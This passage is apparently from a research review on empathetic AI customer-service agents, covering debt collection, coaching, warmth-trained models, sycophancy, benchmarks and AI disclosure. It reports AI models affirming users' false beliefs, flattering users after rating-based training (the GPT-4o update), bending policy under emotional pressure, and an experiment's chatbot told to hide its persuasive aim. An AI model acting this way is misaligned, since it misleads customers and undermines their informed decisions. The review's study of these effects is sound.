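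That suggestion could help reconcile the two studies. The agents in the emotion experiments didn't disclose that they were AI, and if borrowers took them for people, they would have felt as bound by a promise as they would to a human caller. The emotional instructions may also have mattered, because Choi's study didn't vary how the callers sounded. The Chinese lender's system was also old. Its biggest improvement came in the autumn of 2021, and a current voice agent would handle a difficult call far better.

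Short-term figures can overstate the benefit of a better AI. The upgraded AI collected 3 percentage points more by day five, but the human callers who took over on day six then collected 3 points less, so the total hardly changed. The better AI had mostly reached borrowers who were about to pay anyway. An advantage of 49% to 94% would be worth much less to a lender if employees would have collected the same payments the following week.

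Borrowers seem to have gained little from paying a few days sooner. At the Chinese lender, late charges were 0.2% of the overdue amount for the median borrower and 0.7% on average. Paying sooner mattered more for people close to 90 days late, because at 90 days the company reported borrowers to credit agencies and stopped lending to them.

Results for human callers are more encouraging. In *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (2025), late borrowers who spoke with a randomly assigned bank employee were more likely to settle the debt than those who spoke to nobody, and less likely to fall behind again. The likeability of the employee's voice also made a significant difference. A pleasant manner can apparently help with repayment without harming the relationship, at least when the caller is human.

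In *Emotion vs. information*, Jing, Xu and colleagues compared AI and human calls to potential customers of a large securities company, and ran a randomised online experiment to explain the differences. They concluded that the AI's better information can raise people's intention to become customers, while its lack of empathy can lower it. If so, more convincing empathy should help such an agent, but to establish that, a study would have to compare more and less empathetic versions of the same AI rather than an AI with a person.

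### Exercise habits

In exercise coaching, unlike debt collection, the agent and the user work toward the same goal. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three versions of a WhatsApp coach on GPT-4o that differed in empathy. The plain version had instructions not to be empathetic, and the standard version showed whatever empathy the model produces by default. The empathetic version looked for openings for empathy in the user's messages, such as self-criticism over a missed walk, and replied in ways modelled on how healthcare professionals answer patients.

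Each participant used all three versions over six weeks, switching every week and talking to the coach every two days. After each conversation, they reported their average daily steps. This design compares people with themselves, so it matters less that some walk more than others. However, the effect of one week's coach can carry over into the next week.

| Average result | Plain | Standard | Empathetic |
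|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Change in daily steps over a week | −96 | +82 | +99 |
| Rating of the coach's empathy | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Helped relieve stress (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 3.36 | 3.22 |
| Overall satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.93 | 3.89 | 3.83 |

No difference in the table is statistically significant. Participants hardly noticed the change in empathy, and on several questions they slightly preferred the plain coach. The versions did differ, because when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the transcripts, it scored the plain coach significantly lower on all three aspects of empathy it assessed. In exit interviews, many participants said they hadn't noticed a change, and one said that empathy wasn't what they wanted from an exercise coach. Of the 106 people who filled in the recruitment survey, more leaned towards a direct coach than an empathetic one.

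The researchers emphasise that steps nevertheless increased more with the empathetic versions. The data support only weak conclusions, because they come from just 13 people, most of them women in their twenties. The difference between the empathetic and plain coaches was 194 steps, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1,400 to 1,800 if the margins in the paper are also 95% intervals and the weeks are independent.

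For comparison, a review cited by Li and colleagues found that older exercise chatbots added an average of 735 steps a day across 19 trials. The coaching study therefore can't rule out that empathy adds twice as many steps as a whole chatbot does, or that it takes nearly as many away. The steps were also self-reported, and users of the standard version had the highest average, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of more empathy leading to more walking.

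Time in the study had a much clearer effect on daily steps than the coach's manner did. Daily steps rose by about 69 for each day that people stayed in, which would add up to about 2,900 over six weeks. Every group had a coach, so it is unclear how much of this increase the chatbots caused. Some participants said they walked more because they knew the coach would ask again in two days, which all three versions did.

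Two results did favour the empathetic coach. Relative to the plain version, participants' intention to follow its advice and their confidence that they could do so each gained 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, or nearly half a point over six weeks. But intention fell with the plain coach. The reported fall is 0.09 points a day, probably a misprint for 0.009, since the larger figure would put the average below the bottom of the scale before the study ended. If the smaller figure is right, the empathetic coach kept people's intentions steady rather than strengthening them.

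Dropping out is a behaviour, and it is more informative than stated intentions. Of the 33 people who began, 18 failed to finish. Nine of them last talked to the plain coach, six to the standard one and three to the empathetic one. This is weak evidence of a difference, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four even if the three versions were equally likely to lose people. The possible difference is worth testing in a larger trial, because a coach can't help someone who has stopped answering.

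One participant enjoyed the empathetic coach under ordinary stress but found its reflective questions overwhelming when stress was high, which echoes the earlier findings about customers in a hurry. An agent that shows more sympathy the more upset the user is could therefore offer the most when people like this participant least want it.

### When employees send the messages

Companies can also use AI to change how their employees write. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 customer service employees and more than 250,000 chats. A tool suggested replies in real time, and the employees decided what to send.

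The company switched the tool on for different employees at different times during 2021. According to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, employees' experience, speed and workload didn't predict when they got the tool, as one would expect if the timing was random. By the end of the year everyone had it, so the comparison is between employees who had the tool and those still waiting for it.

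With suggestions, employees replied 22% faster and sent more messages per chat. Their messages, as categorised by a language model, contained more empathy, information and solutions, with the largest increase in empathy. Customers' sentiment also improved, possibly mainly because replies were faster. Speed, tone and content all changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

New employees sped up the most. The researchers estimate that a hypothetical employee on the first day would respond about 70% faster with the tool. There is weaker evidence that customer sentiment also improved more for new employees. In a check reported in the appendices, the improvement was statistically significant for employees with less than 190 days' experience and not for the rest, but the difference between the two estimates (0.48 and 0.29) could be due to chance.

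Fast replies sometimes did harm. When a chatbot had failed and passed the customer to an employee, a very quick reply made her suspect that she was still talking to a bot, and a longer delay improved her sentiment. The clothing retailer's chatbot also used typing delays to seem more human. Customers apparently take a pause as a sign that a person is there, so a delay that wastes time in a routine contact can reassure them after a chatbot has failed.

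The reason for the contact also mattered. Sentiment improved notably when customers wanted to cancel a subscription, because the tool helped employees find out why and suggest alternatives. This helps the company keep subscribers, but customers are better off only if the alternative suits them and doesn't merely delay a decision they had already made. Because the data measures sentiment, it would count customers as a success if they were cheerful but kept paying for something they didn't use.

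Employees answered repeat complaints faster with the tool, but customer sentiment barely improved because many of these customers had recurring problems, such as failed deliveries, that no message could fix. Alibaba's assistant for employees had a similar limit.

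## Whether warmth costs accuracy and resolution

Most of the experiments so far gave every customer the same facts and varied only the agent's manner. A language model produces manner and facts together, so making it warmer can also change what it tells people. Suppose the parcel customer writes, "I think you have to refund me when a parcel is late", and the shop has no such rule. A neutral agent would probably correct her, but a warmer one might agree, or express so much sympathy that she misses the correction.

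### How training can reward agreement

Language models learn to predict text in *pre-training* and to imitate example answers in *supervised fine-tuning*. Many developers then add *preference training*, which makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that people rate highly. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can make a model more likely to agree with users.

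How sycophantic an agent becomes depends on what else its training rewards. Suppose correcting a customer earns 1 point for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while going along with her mistake earns 0 and 0.8. The correction earns more overall until approval makes up about 71% of the total weight. If graders can barely tell which answer is right, and the correction earns only 0.2 for accuracy, going along with her earns more once approval exceeds a third of the weight. Sycophancy should therefore be hardest to avoid where nobody can easily check the answer.

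Approval may not be the main cause, however. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

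One of the tests measures whether replies validate users and avoid challenging them. Scores on it rose from 41–53% after pre-training to 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes its agent on chats by its most agreeable employees could therefore make it sycophantic without using any customer ratings. But the models tested were small and learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so the result is weak evidence about a large commercial system that keeps learning from its users' ratings.

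### Training models to be warm

The main evidence that warmth itself causes errors comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Nature*). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real user conversations in a warmer style. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama on the rewritten replies.

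The rewriting instructions in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) told GPT-4o to make replies validate users' feelings and sound like a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail unchanged. The training examples were therefore meant to teach only a new manner of replying.

Each model then answered questions with known answers, before and after the training. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models had made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. (The paper's summary gives rises of 10 to 30 points, which must refer to particular models or harder conditions.)

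The researchers also added a sentence to the questions about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model, or the stakes. Some versions also included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| What the user's message added | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
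| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The accuracy gap between the warm models and the originals did not widen significantly when users expressed anger. This matters for customer service because customers who complain are more often angry than sad. False beliefs are a bigger concern, because customers are often wrong about what they are owed. Across the tests, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

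A warm model can mislead someone without endorsing a mistake outright. The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response". A shop's chat agent could mislead the parcel customer in the same way by telling her that her point about refunds is completely understandable and never saying that it is wrong.

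The paper's title says that warmth "can" reduce accuracy, and the researchers' further tests rule out several other explanations. The warm models gave shorter replies, but errors still rose by 7.0 points after adjusting for length. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Four of the five also did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

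In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. So fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause the warm models' additional errors.

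### Warmth or retraining?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* disputes this conclusion. The researchers argue that separating the effect of warm rewriting from that of the conversations themselves requires a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. They built a similar set of 15,870 conversations and fine-tuned three smaller models of about eight billion parameters each on the original replies or on warm rewrites.

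The averages below, calculated across the three models, cover the same four sources of questions that Ibrahim and colleagues used:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Honesty under pressure | 50% | 46% | 55% |

Accuracy fell by similar amounts whether or not the replies were warm. The researchers attribute most of the loss to training on long, casual conversations, which can make a model worse at the short, precise questions used in the tests.

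This is a serious objection, but the two studies used somewhat different tests. Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer in free text, where a reply can soften or avoid a correction. The second team tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, which leave no room to hedge. Ibrahim's warm models also kept most of their scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The second study also trained smaller models on far more data, and both differences could make a model lose more of what it had learned.

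Fine-tuning probably explains part of the damage in small models, but the cold-style result still suggests that warmth does some harm in larger ones. To settle the question, researchers would have to train three versions of a large model, one each on original, warm and cold replies, and test them in free text with users who state false beliefs. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so neither study measures the size of the effect in the agents companies now use.

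Emotional customers may cause problems even for models without warmth training. When the second team added emotional sentences to medical reasoning questions, the accuracy of the Llama model without this training fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering. But emotional questions made every model version tested more honest under pressure. An upset user can apparently make a model more cautious, as well as more likely to agree.

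### A warm tone set by instructions

Most companies set a model's tone through a *system prompt*, instructions the model reads before each conversation, rather than by retraining it. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of their original models the same instructions they had used to rewrite the training data. Accuracy often fell, but usually by less than after fine-tuning, and the results varied more between models and tasks. Performance fell most when users held false beliefs, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama model.

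*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* compared eight sets of instructions on two models. GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics problems fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6% as the instructions to be warm became stronger. Instructing the model to be warm in every reply lowered its general knowledge score from 73.2% to 62.0%.

The same prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because its detailed instructions led the model to work through each problem more carefully. But it cut Llama's medical reasoning score from 43.4% to 21.7%. A company therefore can't assume that a warm prompt will have the same effect on different models or different kinds of questions.

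Instructions that limit warmth to emotional messages did better. When prompted to be empathetic about feelings and direct about facts, GPT-4o-mini stayed within about one point of its best mathematics score and got its highest score on general knowledge. This change is easy to make and well suited to customer service, where most messages combine a feeling with a question about an order.

No prompt eliminated sycophancy. Even with the best instructions, GPT-4o-mini took the user's side in 89% of the test questions and Llama did so in 77%. Adding "don't just agree with the customer" to a prompt is therefore unlikely to be enough. In the test questions, users state their views on matters such as politics and philosophy, so these rates don't show how often a model would misstate a refund policy.

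### When users reward agreement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It finished the release on April 25 and started withdrawing the update on April 28. ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a customer-facing agent, but OpenAI's account of its testing, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes checks much like those a service team would run.

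The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI thinks this reward, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The update generally did well in tests on prepared questions. OpenAI then ran an *A/B test*, a field experiment that gives a small share of users the new version, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. It put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts and released the update.

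In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Satisfaction scores are also short-term feedback, since customers give them before they know whether the agent's promises will be kept. Adding more customers to the A/B test wouldn't help, because they would also rate too early.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even when ratings look good. A service team could do the equivalent by checking a sample of highly rated chats against company policy.

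Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used controlled experiments to measure the gap between users' ratings and their interests. They first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

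In the most realistic experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in an eight-round chat. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that endorsed what they had done or one that questioned it. All answers below are on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Effect of the agreeable model |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict | −0.49 |
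| Rating of the quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the model again | +0.61 |

People preferred the agreeable models, even though these left them less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeable one. Participants couldn't easily detect the problem, since many described agreeable models as objective, fair or honest.

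In a separate experiment with 804 people and imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone, so that some replies sounded warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. In both tones, replies that agreed with people made them feel more right and less willing to repair the conflict. Tone itself had no significant effect on either outcome.

This suggests that a kind correction can work as well as a blunt one, which is encouraging for companies that want a warm agent. It also means that making a sycophantic agent sound colder would not protect customers. The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and left out neutral replies, because people tended to read those as approval. A service agent may face the same problem if it neither confirms nor corrects the parcel customer's idea about refunds, since she could well take that as a yes.

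### Solving the case within company policy

The studies of warmth and sycophancy used quiz questions and personal advice. A customer-facing agent must also follow rules and change records, and benchmarks like τ-Bench test whether it can do both. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the agent talks to a simulated customer, works with the company's systems, and has to satisfy the customer without breaking a written policy.

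In the follow-up, τ²-Bench, some tasks require the agent to change a record and others require it to refuse, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026). An agent that always complies or always refuses will therefore fail some of them. In the telecoms tasks, the customer has to take some of the steps herself, and the agent has to guide her through them in the right order.

Excessive sympathy can lower an agent's score on the benchmarks in this way. A separate set of checks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) is more explicit. Under these checks, an agent violates policy if it makes an unauthorised exception in response to an emotional appeal or bends a rule because a customer threatens to complain.

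An agent can break a rule and still leave the final record correct. *CXBench* describes an agent that processes a return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation. The database ends up right, but if the customer was only asking about her options, the agent has made the decision for her. A warm agent that is eager to help could plausibly make this mistake more often, but testing that would require running the same agent with warm and neutral instructions.

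Reliability matters as well as the average score. *Pass^1* is the share of tasks that an agent completes on one attempt, and *pass^4* is the share it completes on all four attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would have a pass^4 of only about 41%. A customer with a common problem would then get a different result depending on when she asked.

Sierra, which sells customer service agents and publishes these benchmarks, reports that the leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecoms tasks on a single attempt. They do much worse on τ-Knowledge, a newer test in which agents must find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents before acting on them. When Sierra released it in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on one attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts.

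If every task had been equally hard, a 25.5% success rate would have produced a pass^4 of about 0.4%. The actual figure was much higher because the model completed some tasks fairly reliably and almost never completed many others. Giving it the right documents raised its single-attempt score to only about 40%, so finding the rules was just part of the difficulty.

Later models more than doubled the pass^4 score but still failed about 60% of tasks, according to ZenML, which keeps a database of how companies use language models. In knowledge-heavy cases like these, an agent's ability to solve the problem probably matters far more than its tone.

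Voice agents do worse than text agents even under ideal conditions, and Sierra found that the gap widens with realistic audio. The usual problem is identifying the customer. When an agent mishears a name or an email address, it can't open the customer's account, and everything after that fails. A sympathetic voice might keep the caller calmer, as it did at the simulated bank, but the agent still couldn't open the account.

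### How agents handle complaints

Complaints test both an agent's manner and its ability to solve problems. In the simulation by Ng and colleagues, an AI judge scored each agent from 1 to 5 on three measures based on research into what customers consider fair after a service failure. *Interactional justice* is how well the agent treats the customer, *procedural justice* is how well it runs the process, and *distributive justice* is whether the remedy suits the failure and the harm it caused. The researchers also recorded whether the simulated customer accepted the outcome and how much goodwill compensation the agent offered.

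These are each model's averages across the five industries in the test (airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride-hailing and delivery):

| Model | Treatment | Process | Remedy | Customers who accepted | Goodwill offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 89% | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 96% | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 89% | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 78% | 44 |
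| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 58% | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 76% | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 57% | 39 |

Models that scored higher on how they treated customers also scored higher on process and choice of remedy. If good manners generally came at the expense of competence, those models should have tended to score lower on the other two measures. The pattern doesn't rule out a trade-off within a single model, because more capable models may do everything better. A judge's favorable impression of a reply may also raise all three scores.

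GPT-4o mini offered about three times as much money as Llama, but its customers accepted the outcome much less often. Every model scored higher for the remedy than for its treatment of the customer, which suggests that the agents were better at choosing a reasonable offer than at dealing with the person complaining.

Many agents made that offer almost at once. Qwen3-32B offered goodwill in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed only about a fifth of the relevant information. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 31% of conversations and more often waited until its second reply. Ng and colleagues found that such conversations could stay polite and cooperative while the agent learned little and made little progress. A satisfaction score might well not reflect this, because the customer receives some money and comes away with a pleasant impression.

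Agents that had the full story from the start also responded with more empathy. This reverses the usual advice to begin with sympathy. An agent that first learns that the late parcel was a birthday present has something specific to sympathise with, and knows that delivery by Sunday matters more to this customer than a voucher.

Customers' manner also affected the agents, which often failed to take the initiative with passive customers and sometimes conceded too much to aggressive ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found no extra loss of accuracy when users expressed anger, but they used quiz questions, which don't test the effect of repeated pushback. Sustained pressure over several turns may be a better test of whether an agent keeps to its policy.

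The simulation can't show whether any real problem was solved. The agents had no company policy manuals or working tools, the customers were simulated, and there were no human employees for comparison. A customer who "accepted" had agreed to an offer, but at a real company that offer would still have to comply with policy and be applied to the customer's account.

### Training warmth and accuracy together

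The research on complaints also offers some of the best evidence that one agent can learn both. Ng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on good examples of complaint handling, then used preference training to target the faults they had found. On complaints outside the training set, its score for treatment rose from 2.85 to 3.69 and for process from 2.76 to 3.46. Acceptance rose from 79% to 96%, while the average goodwill offer fell from 86 to 45.

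Even without training, a written procedure raised GPT-5's scores for treatment from 3.17 to 3.86 and for process from 3.35 to 3.83, with almost no change in goodwill. Adding examples of past cases to the procedure removed most of these gains, perhaps because the model had difficulty reconciling the examples with the general rules. A clear procedure is probably the cheapest thing for a company to try first.

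These results show that considerate treatment and good process can improve together, but the simulation didn't check facts. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* did check them. Its researchers built a training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, and matched the tone of each answer to the task: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm where the user was wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. They also built a second version with the same questions but only warm answers.

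With this more relevant training data, most of the earlier losses in accuracy disappeared, even in the always-warm version. Llama's mathematics score fell by 1 point instead of 14, and its score on common misconceptions didn't fall. Warm training can therefore preserve factual knowledge if the examples resemble the work the agent will do.

Honesty was harder to preserve. The researchers used a test of whether a model, when a prompt puts pressure on it, contradicts the answer it gives without pressure:

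| Model | Change in honesty, always warm | Change in honesty, tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −23 points | −8 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 points | +20 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −13 points | −6 points |

In all three models, the always-warm version was less honest than the original, and matching the tone to the task gave a better result. This fits poorly with the paper's title, because warmth seems to be at least partly responsible. However, the test has only 125 questions, and its results varied widely. For example, fine-tuning on ordinary conversations doubled Qwen3-8B's honesty score, with or without warmth.

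Matching the tone also has drawbacks. On automated measures of empathy, the always-warm version scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons, while the matched version sometimes scored below the original model. Sycophancy also stayed high. The matched training raised the share of questions on which Llama didn't side with the user only from 3.7% to 9.6%.

The trade-off was clearer in a preliminary experiment that used reinforcement learning with a reward centred on empathy. The one model tested gave more empathetic replies, but its factual recall and honesty weakened. The researchers suggest rewarding empathy and correctness together. The shop would then reward its agent for a kind reply about the late parcel only when what the agent says about the refund is true.

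## What happens when customers know the empathy comes from a machine

A kind agent that gets every fact about a refund right can still leave the customer believing that she is typing to a person called Emma. Telling her that the agent is an AI corrects that belief, and disclosure has the longest experimental record of any ethical constraint on customer-facing agents. Companies worry that it undoes whatever the agent's sympathetic sentences achieved.

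### Sales calls with and without disclosure

The best-known result comes from Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, who worked with an online financial services company in Asia. More than 6,200 customers received a highly structured sales call. According to Leeuwis, in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, the company was offering to renew the loans of borrowers with good credit, and the caller mentioned a promotion that would expire in 24 hours. Chance decided which of six callers each customer got:

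- an employee from the bottom fifth by recent performance
- an employee from the top fifth
- a chatbot that never disclosed what it was
- a chatbot that disclosed it before the conversation
- a chatbot that disclosed it after the conversation
- a chatbot that disclosed it only after the customer had decided.

Luo and colleagues found that a chatbot sold as well as proficient employees, and four times as well as inexperienced ones, when customers weren't told it was a chatbot. Telling customers before the conversation cut its purchase rate by 79.7%, to about the level of the company's weakest sellers. Customers who were told were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although only the disclosure had changed.

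Much of the loss came from people who wouldn't talk to a machine. Leeuwis reports that more than 56% of customers hung up after the early disclosure. Hang-ups alone would have cut purchases by a little over half, but purchases fell by four-fifths, so the customers who stayed on the line bought at best about half as often as customers of the undisclosed chatbot.

Disclosing after the decision cost the company almost nothing, which is unsurprising because the customer had already made up her mind. Early disclosure also did less harm among customers who had used AI before. (Leeuwis goes further and says that these customers bought more after an early disclosure, but the paper's abstract claims only that experience softened the harm.)

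The experiment did not vary empathy, and its scripted caller predates today's language models. It also involved unsolicited sales calls, which people have good reason to cut short. A customer who has contacted a shop about a missing parcel wants help and is less likely to leave. The lost sales also did not necessarily harm customers, since some of the people who hung up may have been better off without another loan.

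### Later tests of disclosure

The loss was much smaller when the caller had work to offer. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, early disclosure reduced truck drivers' responses to the chatbot by about 11%. Human-like speech, which consisted of interjections and the filler words people use when they hesitate, raised the response rate by 5.6%, the length of the conversation by 24.9% and drivers' intention to accept the order by 10.1%.

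Outcomes still improved when the chatbot both disclosed that it was a machine and used human-like speech. But if the two effects were additive, a 5.6% gain in the response rate would offset only about half of an 11% loss. It is somewhat odd for an agent to say "um" after this disclosure, but a driver who has heard it knows that a machine is producing the hesitation.

Disclosure can even help in some settings. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* combined a field experiment on social media with a survey experiment and found that disclosing ChatGPT's help in writing an advertisement had a positive effect. An advertisement requires less trust than a conversation, so this is weak evidence about service agents.

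The most informative recent experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), had 1,500 UK adults chat live with a current language model that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a prominent card before the chat and a banner throughout it saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same disclosure plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim of persuading them.

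| What participants saw | Change in support for the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | +12.6 |
| AI label | +13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | +6.3 |

The AI label made practically no difference to persuasion. An *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a size chosen in advance, ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found the conversation.

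The likely reason is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98–99% of participants said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. In Luo's experiment, by contrast, 97% of customers did not recognise the undisclosed caller as a machine, according to Leeuwis. An AI label can only change the reactions of people who would not otherwise have realised they were dealing with an AI, so it should matter more on a convincing phone call than in an ordinary chat window.

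This result is reassuring for companies that disclose, but it doesn't show that people no longer mind dealing with a machine. If participants had already rated the chatbot lower for being an AI, the label would not have lowered their ratings further. The experiment would have needed a group who believed they were talking to a person to detect this.

Telling people the chatbot's purpose halved its persuasive effect. They found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They did not become significantly angrier or leave early, but everyone had to complete two rounds of chat before moving on, whereas real customers could have left sooner.

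The experiment concerned politics. The third group learned the chatbot's purpose, method and concealment at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. A shop could face a similar reaction if its customers learned that the agent had instructions to offer a voucher before mentioning a refund. Customers wouldn't learn about those instructions just from knowing that the agent is an AI.

### The same words under two labels

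Disclosure experiments in the field measure the combined effect of a machine's performance and customers' beliefs about it. *Label experiments* separate the two by telling people that a person or an AI wrote a message, whether or not that is true. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people in this research rate AI-written language as more empathic, but rate the same text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it.

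Yin, Jia and Wakslak measured both effects in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Participants recorded themselves describing a complex situation in their lives. Later they read a reply from either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat, with a label that was true for some and false for others. A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reran the study's open data on 455 people. The average effects below follow from its results, assuming groups of equal size:

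| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Effect of an AI writing the reply | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.60 | −0.70 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.70 | −0.34 |
| Feeling understood by the responder | +0.74 | −0.73 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.67 | −0.96 |

For feeling heard, these are standardised differences of about 0.44 and 0.52. The label lowered scores by the same amount for human and AI replies, so the two effects can be added. An honestly labelled AI reply would score about 0.1 points below an honestly labelled human one, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.3. In USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, Wakslak says the effects essentially cancel out.

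The AI label lowered ratings of connection most and ratings of accuracy least. People seem to accept that a machine can summarise their situation correctly, but are slower to feel close to it. The human replies also came from untrained strangers, and Bing Chat offered mostly emotional support and few practical suggestions. Bing Chat's approach may suit someone describing a family problem, but the parcel customer needs to know where her parcel is.

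Rubin and colleagues tested how people's beliefs about who wrote a reply affect their response to it. In the nine studies of *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), with 6,282 participants in total, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written it. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and had more positive and fewer negative feelings after receiving them. The result held across different language models, reply lengths and delays.

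Zhao (2025) repeated the first of these studies as a Stanford course project, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model than the original study's GPT-4. Among the 272 people in the analysis, replies labelled as human averaged 9.15 out of 10 for empathy, and those labelled as AI averaged 8.46. The standardised difference was 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original. The sample is too small to show that the penalty has grown, but the result gives no sign that better models have removed it.

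The penalty for labelling a reply as AI depends on the kind of empathy it expresses. In one of Rubin's studies, the AI's replies emphasised understanding the person, sharing their feelings or caring about them. According to Harvard's summary, replies that expressed understanding got almost the same ratings whether they were labelled as AI or human, while the other two kinds seemed more empathic with the human label. Zhao's participants showed a similar pattern when they rated the three aspects of empathy separately.

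An agent that discloses that it is a machine should therefore lose less by saying "This is the second late delivery, and it's a birthday present" than by saying "I feel awful about this." The label studies concerned personal experiences rather than customer service, so this is an inference, but it is consistent with the reactance to "I share your frustration" in *Bots with Empathy*.

Splitting the work between a person and an AI may not avoid the penalty. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as more empathic when it was labelled as written by a human than by an AI (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42). Advice labelled as the work of a human and an AI together was rated no more empathic than advice labelled as AI alone. Customers might likewise find an employee's sympathetic message less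 empathic if they know an AI drafted it. Rubin and colleagues found that participants who merely suspected that a human had used AI rated the reply lower, although Zhao's smaller study found no significant effect of this kind.

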